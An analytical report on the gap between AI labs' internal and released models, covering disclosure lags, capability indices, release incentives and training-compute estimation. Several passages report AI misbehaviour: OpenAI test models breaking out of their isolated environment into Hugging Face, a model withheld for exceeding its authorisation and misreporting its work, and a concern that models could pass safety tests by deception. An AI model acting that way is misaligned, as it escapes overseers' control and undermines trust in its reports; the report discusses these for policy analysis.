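| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equal at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, predicts text better than either but scores only 10 points above GPT-4o. Ranking OpenAI's models by log-perplexity alone would have put GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 was much more capable. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

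Pachocki had already conceded that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering log-perplexity. The two men disagree mainly about how much this matters. Pachocki thinks a model's abilities come from pretraining and that later training draws them out. On this view, the score indicates what a model could become, and OpenAI built reasoning models because GPT-4 was good at reasoning step by step. Kaplan's figures show how much can depend on the later training, and they rule out using the score alone to estimate what a company can do today. They don't refute Pachocki's view of where abilities come from.

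Comparing companies is harder still. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks scores from different labs can't be compared directly. One reason is that labs choose different test text. OpenAI's figures, for example, come from tests on its internal code, which no other lab can use.

Another reason is that labs split text into tokens differently. Suppose −ln p adds up to 250 over a passage. A model that splits the passage into 250 tokens scores 1.0, while one that splits it into 200 longer tokens scores 1.25, although both predict the passage equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worried that the chart does not correct for this. If so, part of the flat stretch could be an artefact. OpenAI also acknowledges that the amount of test text is small. Labs could remove the first two problems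 by scoring their models on a shared text and dividing by its length in characters.

### Proofs that anyone can check

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that found it. In a proof language such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and each step of the argument as code, and a small program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. People still need to check that the formal theorem matches the original problem. After that, they can know the result is correct without trusting the company, but they still have to rely on its account of how much humans helped.

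Astra solved ten open problems before its release. Because the proofs can be checked by machine, they are strong evidence that OpenAI's best model could do at least this much by the start of August, a month before the public could use it.

It is much harder to tell how far the model exceeded that minimum. Ten solutions could come from twelve attempted problems or from a thousand. OpenAI has given its models open problems for more than a year, so it is in a position to know how often each model failed. Publishing the number of attempts would make its successes far more informative. Pachocki's post gives only an impression of the success rate, though a striking one. After the switch to the model that scored 0.76, solutions to questions that staff had long thought about appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

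To find out whether a proof reveals a gap between internal and public models, an outsider can give the same problem to the best released model. That model must have finished training before the proof came out and must have no internet access, so that it can't have seen the answer. If it solves the problem, the proof is no evidence of a hidden capability. A failure could mean that the company has a better model, or that it spent much more computing power on the attempt. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power to run their models as outsiders do. A failed attempt with an ordinary amount of computing power is therefore weak evidence that the internal model is better.

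A model's progress on proofs is a poor guide to its progress on other kinds of work. Computers can grade mathematics exactly, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning, so a model could improve enormously at mathematics without getting much better at choosing a research project. METR had the same concern about its own estimate, limiting the doubling to well-specified tasks because it was less sure of the gains on broader ones.

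### Leaks and staff accounts

When news of Mythos leaked in March, Anthropic called the model a "step change". Twelve days later it published test results that put the model 5.8 points above the trend, which supported the description. But companies often describe new models this way, and nobody could have derived a figure from the phrase. Reports about Q* in 2023 and Spud in 2026 revealed even less, mainly that projects with those codenames existed. Leaks are most useful for dating a model, and estimating its capability usually requires better evidence.

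Staff can describe working with an unreleased model, but they are bad at quantifying how much it helps them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees reported by emoji reaction that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026 as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

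METR (2026) had already criticised similar evidence in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that a staff survey revealed little about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the earlier estimate of a fourfold productivity gain. Read straightforwardly, the estimate means AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The essay calls this very unlikely.

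Counting output, like asking for opinions, can give a misleading estimate of productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributed per day by the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

A twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. But each experiment still has to run, and many lead nowhere. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half as long (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5). The 55% is only illustrative, since nobody outside Anthropic knows the real share. Staff reports are therefore a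 bad basis for estimating how far ahead the internal models are. The rise from one poll to the next may be more informative than the figures themselves, if similar people answered each time.

### Turning a lag into index points

An analyst can convert a disclosure lag into a capability gap by multiplying the lag in years by the yearly rise in the index. At Anthropic's earlier rate of 13.6 AECI points a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 4.5 points. At 1.9 times that rate, the gap is about 8.6 points.

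The table applies this to lags of 2.3 months (the median for recent models), 4 months (the example), and 7 months (the median for all cases measured from the end of training).

| Lag | Old rate (13.6 points a year) | 1.4 times the old rate | 1.9 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 months | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 4 months | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| 7 months | 7.9 | 11.1 | 15.1 |

On Kaplan's scores, o3 was 6.5 points above o1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 10 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A gap of 8.6 points falls between those two improvements, so a company with a gap that size would have a model noticeably better than any the public can use.

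For Anthropic, the recent median lag and the 1.9 multiplier give a gap of about 5 points, but the uncertainty is large. A lag of 1.3 months with a multiplier of 1.1 gives less than 2 points, and a lag of 3.3 months with a multiplier of 2.9 gives almost 11.

The baseline is slightly uncertain too. Anthropic's figure of 13.6 includes Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after October 2025, where METR divides the two periods. Multiplying 13.6 by 1.9 gives 25.8 points a year, but dprkay reads the recent trend on METR's chart as 29. At 29 points a year, a four-month lag equals 9.7 points.

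These are AECI points, so a forecaster working with Epoch's public index should use that index's slope. The two scales don't match because few results connect Anthropic's internal benchmarks with Epoch's data, according to notes titled *Epoch AI*.

Converting days into points assumes steady progress, so it can badly underestimate the gap when a company makes a sudden advance. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company described it. At the old rate of progress, 42 days correspond to 1.6 points, but the model was 5.8 points above the trend line, so the gap during those weeks was probably several times larger than the conversion would give.

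A published score for an unreleased model avoids this problem. In November, Anthropic published a score for an internal model that Mowshowitz takes to be Model 4. Subtracting the best released Claude model's score from it gives the gap at that date without the conversion, which analysts need mainly for companies that publish no such score.

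## Judging whether the lag will widen or narrow

Past disclosure lags are a good guide to future ones only if companies' reasons for releasing or withholding models stay the same. Several of those reasons changed during 2026, and not all in the same direction.

### Reasons to release early

Competition is probably the strongest reason for a company to release its best model, since holding it back risks losing customers to anyone selling a similar one. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V4, an open-weight model family, and it later made permanent a discount that cut V4-Pro's price to about $0.87 per million output tokens. OpenAI was charging $30 for GPT-5.5, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). OpenAI can charge 34 times as much only while its model is clearly better, so it has to keep releasing newer ones.

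Investors add to the pressure to release models, because an unreleased model brings in no sales. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies, then preparing to go public, as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while also convincing governments that their models were safe.

Recruitment may matter too, though the evidence is thin. In their AI Frontiers article on hidden models, Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya thought that very strict security could deter talented people used to Silicon Valley's open culture. Having to keep their work secret for a long time could also deter them.

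### Reasons to wait

OpenAI now requires a model to pass one safety review before staff use it for practical work and another before outsiders get it. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

A lab may also delay releasing a model because it costs too much to run. In one of the drafts it leaked in March, Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and promised to make it much more efficient before any general release, The Decoder reported. Anthropic publicly said it withheld Mythos Preview because of the risk of hacking, but cost alone might have delayed it, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

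Labs sometimes hold back only part of a model for fear of misuse. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September, it planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, so the lag was longer for those abilities than for the rest of the model.

The US government has become another source of delay. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The arrangement is voluntary, and a White House official told CNBC that companies still decide when to release their models, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. However, VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the National Security Agency sometimes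 slows unreleased ones. The export controls that took Fable 5 off the market in June make his account easier to believe.

Officials have also reduced what the public learns about AI models. Soon after the June order, they told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing unit, to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that CAISI kept testing models internally.

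Securities law can delay news about AI models. US rules restrict what a company may publicise around a share offering and bar a listed company from giving important information to selected investors before everyone else. Executives who aren't ready to announce a model publicly therefore have a reason not to mention it at all. But the law can also force disclosure, since a company selling shares has to describe its main risks.

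These delays don't simply add up, because many of them run at the same time. If a company's own tests take 50 days and a 30-day government review runs alongside them, dropping the review saves no time.

A pause in training postpones a company's next capability, but it doesn't lengthen the disclosure lag, which starts only once the company has that capability. In July two OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back a larger reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks. If a company keeps releasing models it has already trained during a pause, the gap between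 what it holds and what the public can use narrows.

### The case that staff learn little early

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research based his guess of 2.5 months partly on competition. He thought OpenAI had lost so much of its lead since ChatGPT that it could no longer risk holding back a leading model for seven months, as it had with GPT-4. Employees mainly learn their own company's secrets, and not all of those. He estimated that being a technical employee probably closes more than half of the knowledge gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive.

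Insiders can be surprised too. ChatGPT's popularity surprised the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was much better than most staff at US companies seem to have expected. Shlegeris added that open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, which would be odd if the leading labs had many important secrets. This point is weaker than it looks, as he partly concedes, because open-weight developers probably relied heavily on distillation, which lets them copy much of a model's ability without knowing how it was made.

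In the spring of 2026, he wrote that he expected the insiders' advantage to shrink at first and then perhaps grow sharply. The growth would come if one company's AI sped up its research enough to put it solidly ahead, because that company would then feel less pressure to release anything. Three events that autumn tested his prediction.

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was more persistent on hard tasks than earlier models, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Pressure from rivals and investors did not force a release, which counts against Shlegeris's main reason for expecting short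 lags. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). If it is at least as capable as GPT-6.1, the public waited only 17 to 47 days longer than planned. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* noted that OpenAI didn't say whether it would go on testing GPT-6.1 internally.

The Axios report by Mills is harder to reconcile with the Redwood view. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than any they had released. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The article came out on 24 November, a week after GPT-6.2 and 15 days after Fable 5.2, so the gap they described was not just the result of a long wait between releases.

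The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, but it gives no test scores and no date for when staff first had the models. "Far more powerful" could describe a gap of 5 index points or 15. Neither company had announced a general halt to releases. Many employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, in which case the models might come out sooner than staff would like.

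If the report is right, the gap widened because two close rivals were both holding back models they could not make safe enough to sell. Shlegeris had not emphasised this reason. He expected a company to hold models back once it was well ahead of its rivals.

The third event concerns encryption. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. VandeHei reports that the labs had been discussing the matter privately with the administration since the summer and that it asked them to pause this work, but he could not establish whether all of them did. The French news agency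 AFP took the joint statement as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

The government's public warning came on 2 December, so the secret lasted at least ten weeks even if the talks began in the last days of summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had all reported progress of this kind to the same government, but none of them went public sooner, even though they were rivals. None could have gained much by publishing a weakness that attackers might use.

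These events suggest that Redwood was roughly right about routine releases, which still arrive every couple of months, but too optimistic about dangerous capabilities. As Shlegeris noted, the labs can also get further ahead while the lag stays at 2.5 months, because they advance more in that time when progress is faster.

### Why the best models may never come out

Delaney and Acharya argued in August 2025 that automating AI research gives companies a reason to hide their best models. Once a model can do the work of software engineers and researchers, selling it lets competitors speed up their work too. A company that keeps the model to itself can build a better one sooner, and has even more reason to keep that one. The gap between internal and public models could therefore grow, and some important systems might never be released.

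Their evidence at the time was suggestive at best. Google was generating over a quarter of its new code with AI, and its engineers had an internal assistant trained on the company's own data. Google would keep such a tool private anyway because it contains company secrets, so the tool is weak evidence that Google was withholding its most capable model.

Anthropic's Model 2 is a better test. The company's August risk report described it as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. This looks like what Delaney and Acharya predicted, but Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*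 (2026). Three months later the company released Fable 5.2, apparently based on a model that finished training after Model 2, so the public may not have waited long for abilities like Model 2's.

The argument depends on whether a month of exclusive use is worth more to a company than a month of sales. Better models make both more valuable, and sales pay for the chips the next model needs. A company may also be able to sell a model while blocking customers from using it for frontier AI research. Anthropic has begun to try this, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. If such blocks work, companies will have much less reason to hide their best models.

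### Whether delay is desirable

Project Glasswing gives the best evidence in favour of delay. In the first month, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier version of Claude had found. About 50 partners found over 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws. The delay gave these defenders a head start, but that protects people only if the defenders use it to fix the flaws, which takes much longer than finding them.

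AI Futures Notes tentatively opposes delaying public release unless the company also slows development and its own internal use. If a company uses a model to do most of its AI research, that model shapes the goals of its successor, which may shape the goals of the next. If the first model has goals its developers didn't intend, it can pass them on long before anyone decides whether to release the later, more dangerous model. A safety test at public release would then come too late, and the later model might be able to pass it by deception.

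On this view, a long delay also does harm. Voters and officials are slower to understand what AI can do, outside researchers can't study the best models or use them for safety work, and fewer people hold the most powerful tools. Sharing a model with selected partners would bring only a small part of the benefit of a full release. AI Futures Notes even suggests that companies should publicly release models that are close to automating AI research before using them for that research.

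Events have supported part of this argument. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased and still being tested, so withholding them from customers didn't prevent the harm. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

AI Futures Notes accepts some strong objections. It grants that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that this matters more for biological weapons, where defence is harder, than for hacking. It also says the biggest drawback of public release may be that rivals can use the model in their own research or train on its outputs, which speeds up the whole field. It still argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the risk of a global catastrophe was low. This is the least convincing part of the case, because hackers could have done a great deal of damage with those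 10,000 flaws without causing a global catastrophe.

A separate dispute concerns who should decide. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for its decision but thought a private company should not be the one to make it. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls the ability to choose who gets frontier models a new form of power. Giving the choice to government would not automatically spread that power. If VandeHei is right, the NSA already influences releases in secret, so the public can't judge its decisions either. Semafor's *View* defends some secrecy, arguing that the government mainly wants a head start on what is coming and that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. That may justify keeping the details of a hacking test private, but it is a poor reason to hide that officials have blocked a model.

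Delaying a model's public release is easiest to justify when the delay is short and defenders have early access. It is hardest to justify when the company uses the model at full speed in the meantime to build the next one, because the internal risks remain and the company's advantage grows.

### Models and methods

A company can release a model quickly and still hide its methods for years. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how to divide training compute between a bigger model and more text, before DeepMind published them in 2022. OpenAI was similarly secretive about using reinforcement learning on chains of thought, although, according to a rumour in Redwood's essay, it wrongly believed its rivals already knew.

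The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Six months is the minimum delay for these papers, because the embargo starts when the work is ready and some papers may never be approved. Google could release several models in that time without explaining what had improved them.

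Rivalry therefore pushes companies to sell models sooner but publish their methods later. Open-weight developers partly make up for this by publishing many of their training techniques, though they too tend to keep their mix of training data secret.

The encryption case shows a different motive for hiding methods. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*, the two labs disclosed that weaknesses existed but withheld how they had tested their models and when they had made the discoveries. Publishing the method could help attackers as well as competitors. Without these details, nobody outside the labs can calculate the true lag.

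### Signs to watch

The table lists developments that outsiders could observe in 2027.

| What to watch | Suggests a narrower gap | Suggests a wider gap |
|---|---|---|
| Days from first staff use to general release | Under two months for most new models | Over three months for several in a row |
| Score of the best internal model minus that of the best released one | Close to zero just after a release | Large even just after a release |
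| What customers can buy | Direct access to the newest model | Finished products built on a model they can't use directly |
| Distance between the leading companies | Several stay level | One pulls clearly ahead |
| CAISI's assessments | Publication resumes | Officials keep the results to themselves |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity chart | Updates that include unreleased models | No further updates |
| Research papers | Methods appear soon after the model | Longer embargoes, or no paper |

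The difference in scores is the most informative of these, because a company can't shrink it by releasing minor updates more often. It is also the rarest, since it requires a company to publish results for a model it hasn't released. The third row deserves more attention than it gets, because some of the people Mills interviewed favoured keeping frontier models inside the companies and giving outsiders access only through products for business, science and mathematics. That would hide the best model's abilities much as selling distilled versions would.

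## Estimating the computing power a capability level needs

An organisation that wants to match a frontier model needs enough chips to train one. To work out how many, an analyst starts with the original model's training compute. Developers rarely publish this, but outsiders can often estimate it from other facts.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method uses the size of the model and the length of its training text:

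training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token in training, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

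If the developer trains on the same text several times, every pass counts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, also corrects for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, by counting only the active parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, using the full number would give an answer 20 times too high.

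The second method uses the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform each second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so large training runs usually reach only 30% to 50% utilisation. Estimating computing power from hardware is the better option for many closed models, because their developers keep parameter and token counts secret, while news of large chip clusters tends to get out.

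GPT-4 is an example. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. If utilisation was about one-third, 90 days of training comes to:

25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 1/3 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

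A hundred days of training gives an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 2.1 × 10^25 that Epoch AI lists. The utilisation is assumed, but varying it from 30% to 50% moves the estimate only from 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25. In its guide, Epoch nevertheless grades the GPT-4 estimate as speculative because it rests on second-hand reports. That grade means the figure could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction, though the error is far smaller if the leak is accurate.

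The estimate also depends on the number format. Newer chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an analyst who guesses the wrong format can get the computing power wrong by a factor of two.

The two methods agree fairly well when both can be used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared them on 23 models and found that their estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The study recommends taking the geometric mean of the two estimates. It also treats the hardware figure as a ceiling, since it usually includes everything the chips did, even work that the first formula misses.

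### From operations to chips

Turning the hardware formula round gives the number of chips for a run of a given size:

chips ≈ training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

Analysts usually state the computing power needed in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power as a given stock of AI chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, it completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations (FLOP) in 90 days. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents, and one of 10^27 FLOP needs about 320,000.

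| Training compute | 90 days | 5.7 months | 8.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 6,800 | 3,500 | 2,300 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 17,000 | 11,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 170,000 | 110,000 |

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips and probably more. His estimate fits the table, since 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 145 days to complete such a run.

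Training runs the size of GPT-4's are now easy for anyone with a modern data centre. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 of them a month. The same site could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about two months if it were devoted to one model.

### How long a run can sensibly last

A small organisation could complete as many operations as a large one by training for several years, but its result would be out of date by the time it finished. This is because a company largely commits itself to its chips and methods when it starts a run, and a rival that starts later can use better ones.

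Suppose a company wants the best possible model on a fixed date and starts training L years before it. The number of operations in the run is proportional to L. But if chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, starting L years early multiplies the value of each operation by e^(−gL). The product, L × e^(−gL), is largest when L = 1/g.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the longest sensible run is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's own median, which has a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead, the longest sensible run falls to 5.7 months, and a run needs more chips to do the same amount of computing in less time.

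Training runs for the largest language models have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. On that trend, they will reach the limit around May 2027, though it could happen anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to maintain the same growth.

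### How better methods lower the requirement

The compute needed for a given capability falls over time as developers find better model designs, training data and training techniques. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it falls by a factor of about six each year.

They first scored 179 models with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using 1,324 benchmark results. They then related each score to training compute:

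C = k × ln F + b

C is the capability score and F is the training compute. The constant k is how much the score rises as compute grows, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. A model with a higher b needs less compute to reach the same score.

It is hard to separate k from b because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Models in one family differ in size but share a training recipe, so b stays the same and k can be calculated from the differences in score. The average k was 0.168. Using this value, they calculated b for every model whose compute was known and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. To keep C constant while b rises by 0.297, ln F has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. Since e^1.77 is about 6,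 the compute requirement falls about sixfold a year.

The result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only twelve models. LLaMA alone implies a fivefold yearly fall, LLaMA 2 fourfold, and LLaMA 3.1 20-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the last figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, plausible values range from no improvement to 50-fold. When the researchers followed the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable, they got about ninefold.

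Their estimate assumes that methods improve equally fast at every scale, which they lacked the data to test. All the models that raised the top score after October 2024 were reasoning models, so part of the sixfold improvement the researchers attribute to training may instead come from the extra computation these models do when they answer.

The next table applies three rates to a capability level that takes 10^26 FLOP today. It gives the H100-equivalents needed for a 90-day run.

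| Yearly fall in compute needed | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 32,000 | 11,000 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 |
| 20 times | 32,000 | 1,600 | 80 |

The uncertainty compounds quickly. At these rates, the four years of progress since OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 would cut the compute needed for a model of that level to between 1.3 × 10^20 and 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a 2,000-fold range. It is much safer to start from a recent model at the level in question and adjust for a year or less.

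### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP each. He added that public estimates had usually been too high. McCandlish published the same figure that day and wrote that many of the models used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心. On the assumptions above, 32,000 H100-equivalents would have been enough to train any of these models in 90 days.

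"Most" allows for exceptions, which could include the largest models. Anthropic's 2026 releases also included small models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, for which a total below 10^26 would be unsurprising. The disclosure matters mainly because at least some frontier models were also below 10^26.

In March 2025 Anthropic had already corrected one outside guess, saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, as Willison (2025) recorded on his blog. That cost can be roughly converted to compute. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $40 million buys 20 million hours, which at 40% utilisation yield 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, also working from the cost, estimated 3.4 × 10^25.

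Kaplan says algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Ho and colleagues found a smaller share. The best models improved by 0.55 points a year on their scale, and better methods alone would have produced about 0.3 points of that, or just over half. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% or 80%. METR found that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come simply from scaling up compute faster, which also supports Kaplan's explanation, at least for his own company.

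Kaplan goes further and thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limits on its own research. If he is right, getting enough chips for a final run will no longer be much of an obstacle to catching up, and knowledge of methods will matter more.

### Estimates inferred from benchmark scores

An analyst can still estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores if the developer reveals nothing about its size, chips or cost. Epoch AI does this by using models of known compute to fit an S-shaped curve relating score to compute for each benchmark. It finds the compute that matches the unknown model's score on each curve, then takes the median. In tests on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The error was larger for DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient Chinese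 model. The method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model was trained with 1.0 × 10^24.

The curves show how much compute older models needed to reach a score. A newer model with better methods needs less, so the curves overestimate its compute. If the compute needed for a given score falls sixfold each year, the estimate for a model one year newer than the comparison group would be six times too high. If Anthropic trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, an analyst with year-old curves would infer 3 × 10^26 and place it well above 10^26. Dividing by six corrects this, but if the right divisor could be anything from 3 to 20, the corrected estimate ranges from 1.5 × 10^25 to 10^26.

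Epoch AI tried to limit this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also gave no estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro, partly because the model was newer than the rest, or for reasoning models, whose scores may relate to training compute differently.

The method can also give too low a figure. Epoch AI's table of large models lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. But when Epoch AI looked at the hardware, it estimated that OpenAI had used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that comes to between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, two to nine times the figure in the table. OpenAI seems to have got less capability out of its chips in that run than its rivals would have. The company, You believes, considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

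Overestimating a new model's compute also leads analysts to underestimate how much methods have improved. If they think the model used twice as much compute as it did, they attribute to chips some of the progress that came from better methods, and their estimate of the improvement in methods is half what it should be. Kaplan's disclosure is therefore a reason to suspect that methods have improved faster than the public data indicate.

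For counting potential rivals, however, a compute figure inferred from benchmarks can be more useful than the true one, because it approximates what a developer with ordinary methods would need rather than what the original developer used. If Anthropic trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, a rival with equally good methods could match it with 32,000 H100-equivalents in 90 days. A rival whose methods were a year behind would need six times as many, about 190,000. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, though he can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. If he is right, most rivals would need more compute than Anthropic did.

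### What a final-run figure leaves out

All these figures cover the run that produced the finished model, and some cover only its pretraining. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Leaving out later training made little difference when developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Erben and colleagues estimate that one later stage for Llama 3.1 405B, further training on examples of good answers, used about 1% as much compute as pretraining.

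Reasoning models changed the split of training compute between pre-training and post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training, which gave better returns at the time.

Reinforcement learning also makes the first formula unreliable, because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If the developer trains on only one in ten of the tokens the model writes, writing takes 20 operations per parameter for every 6 used in training. The difference was more extreme for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues report that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each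 move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the total.

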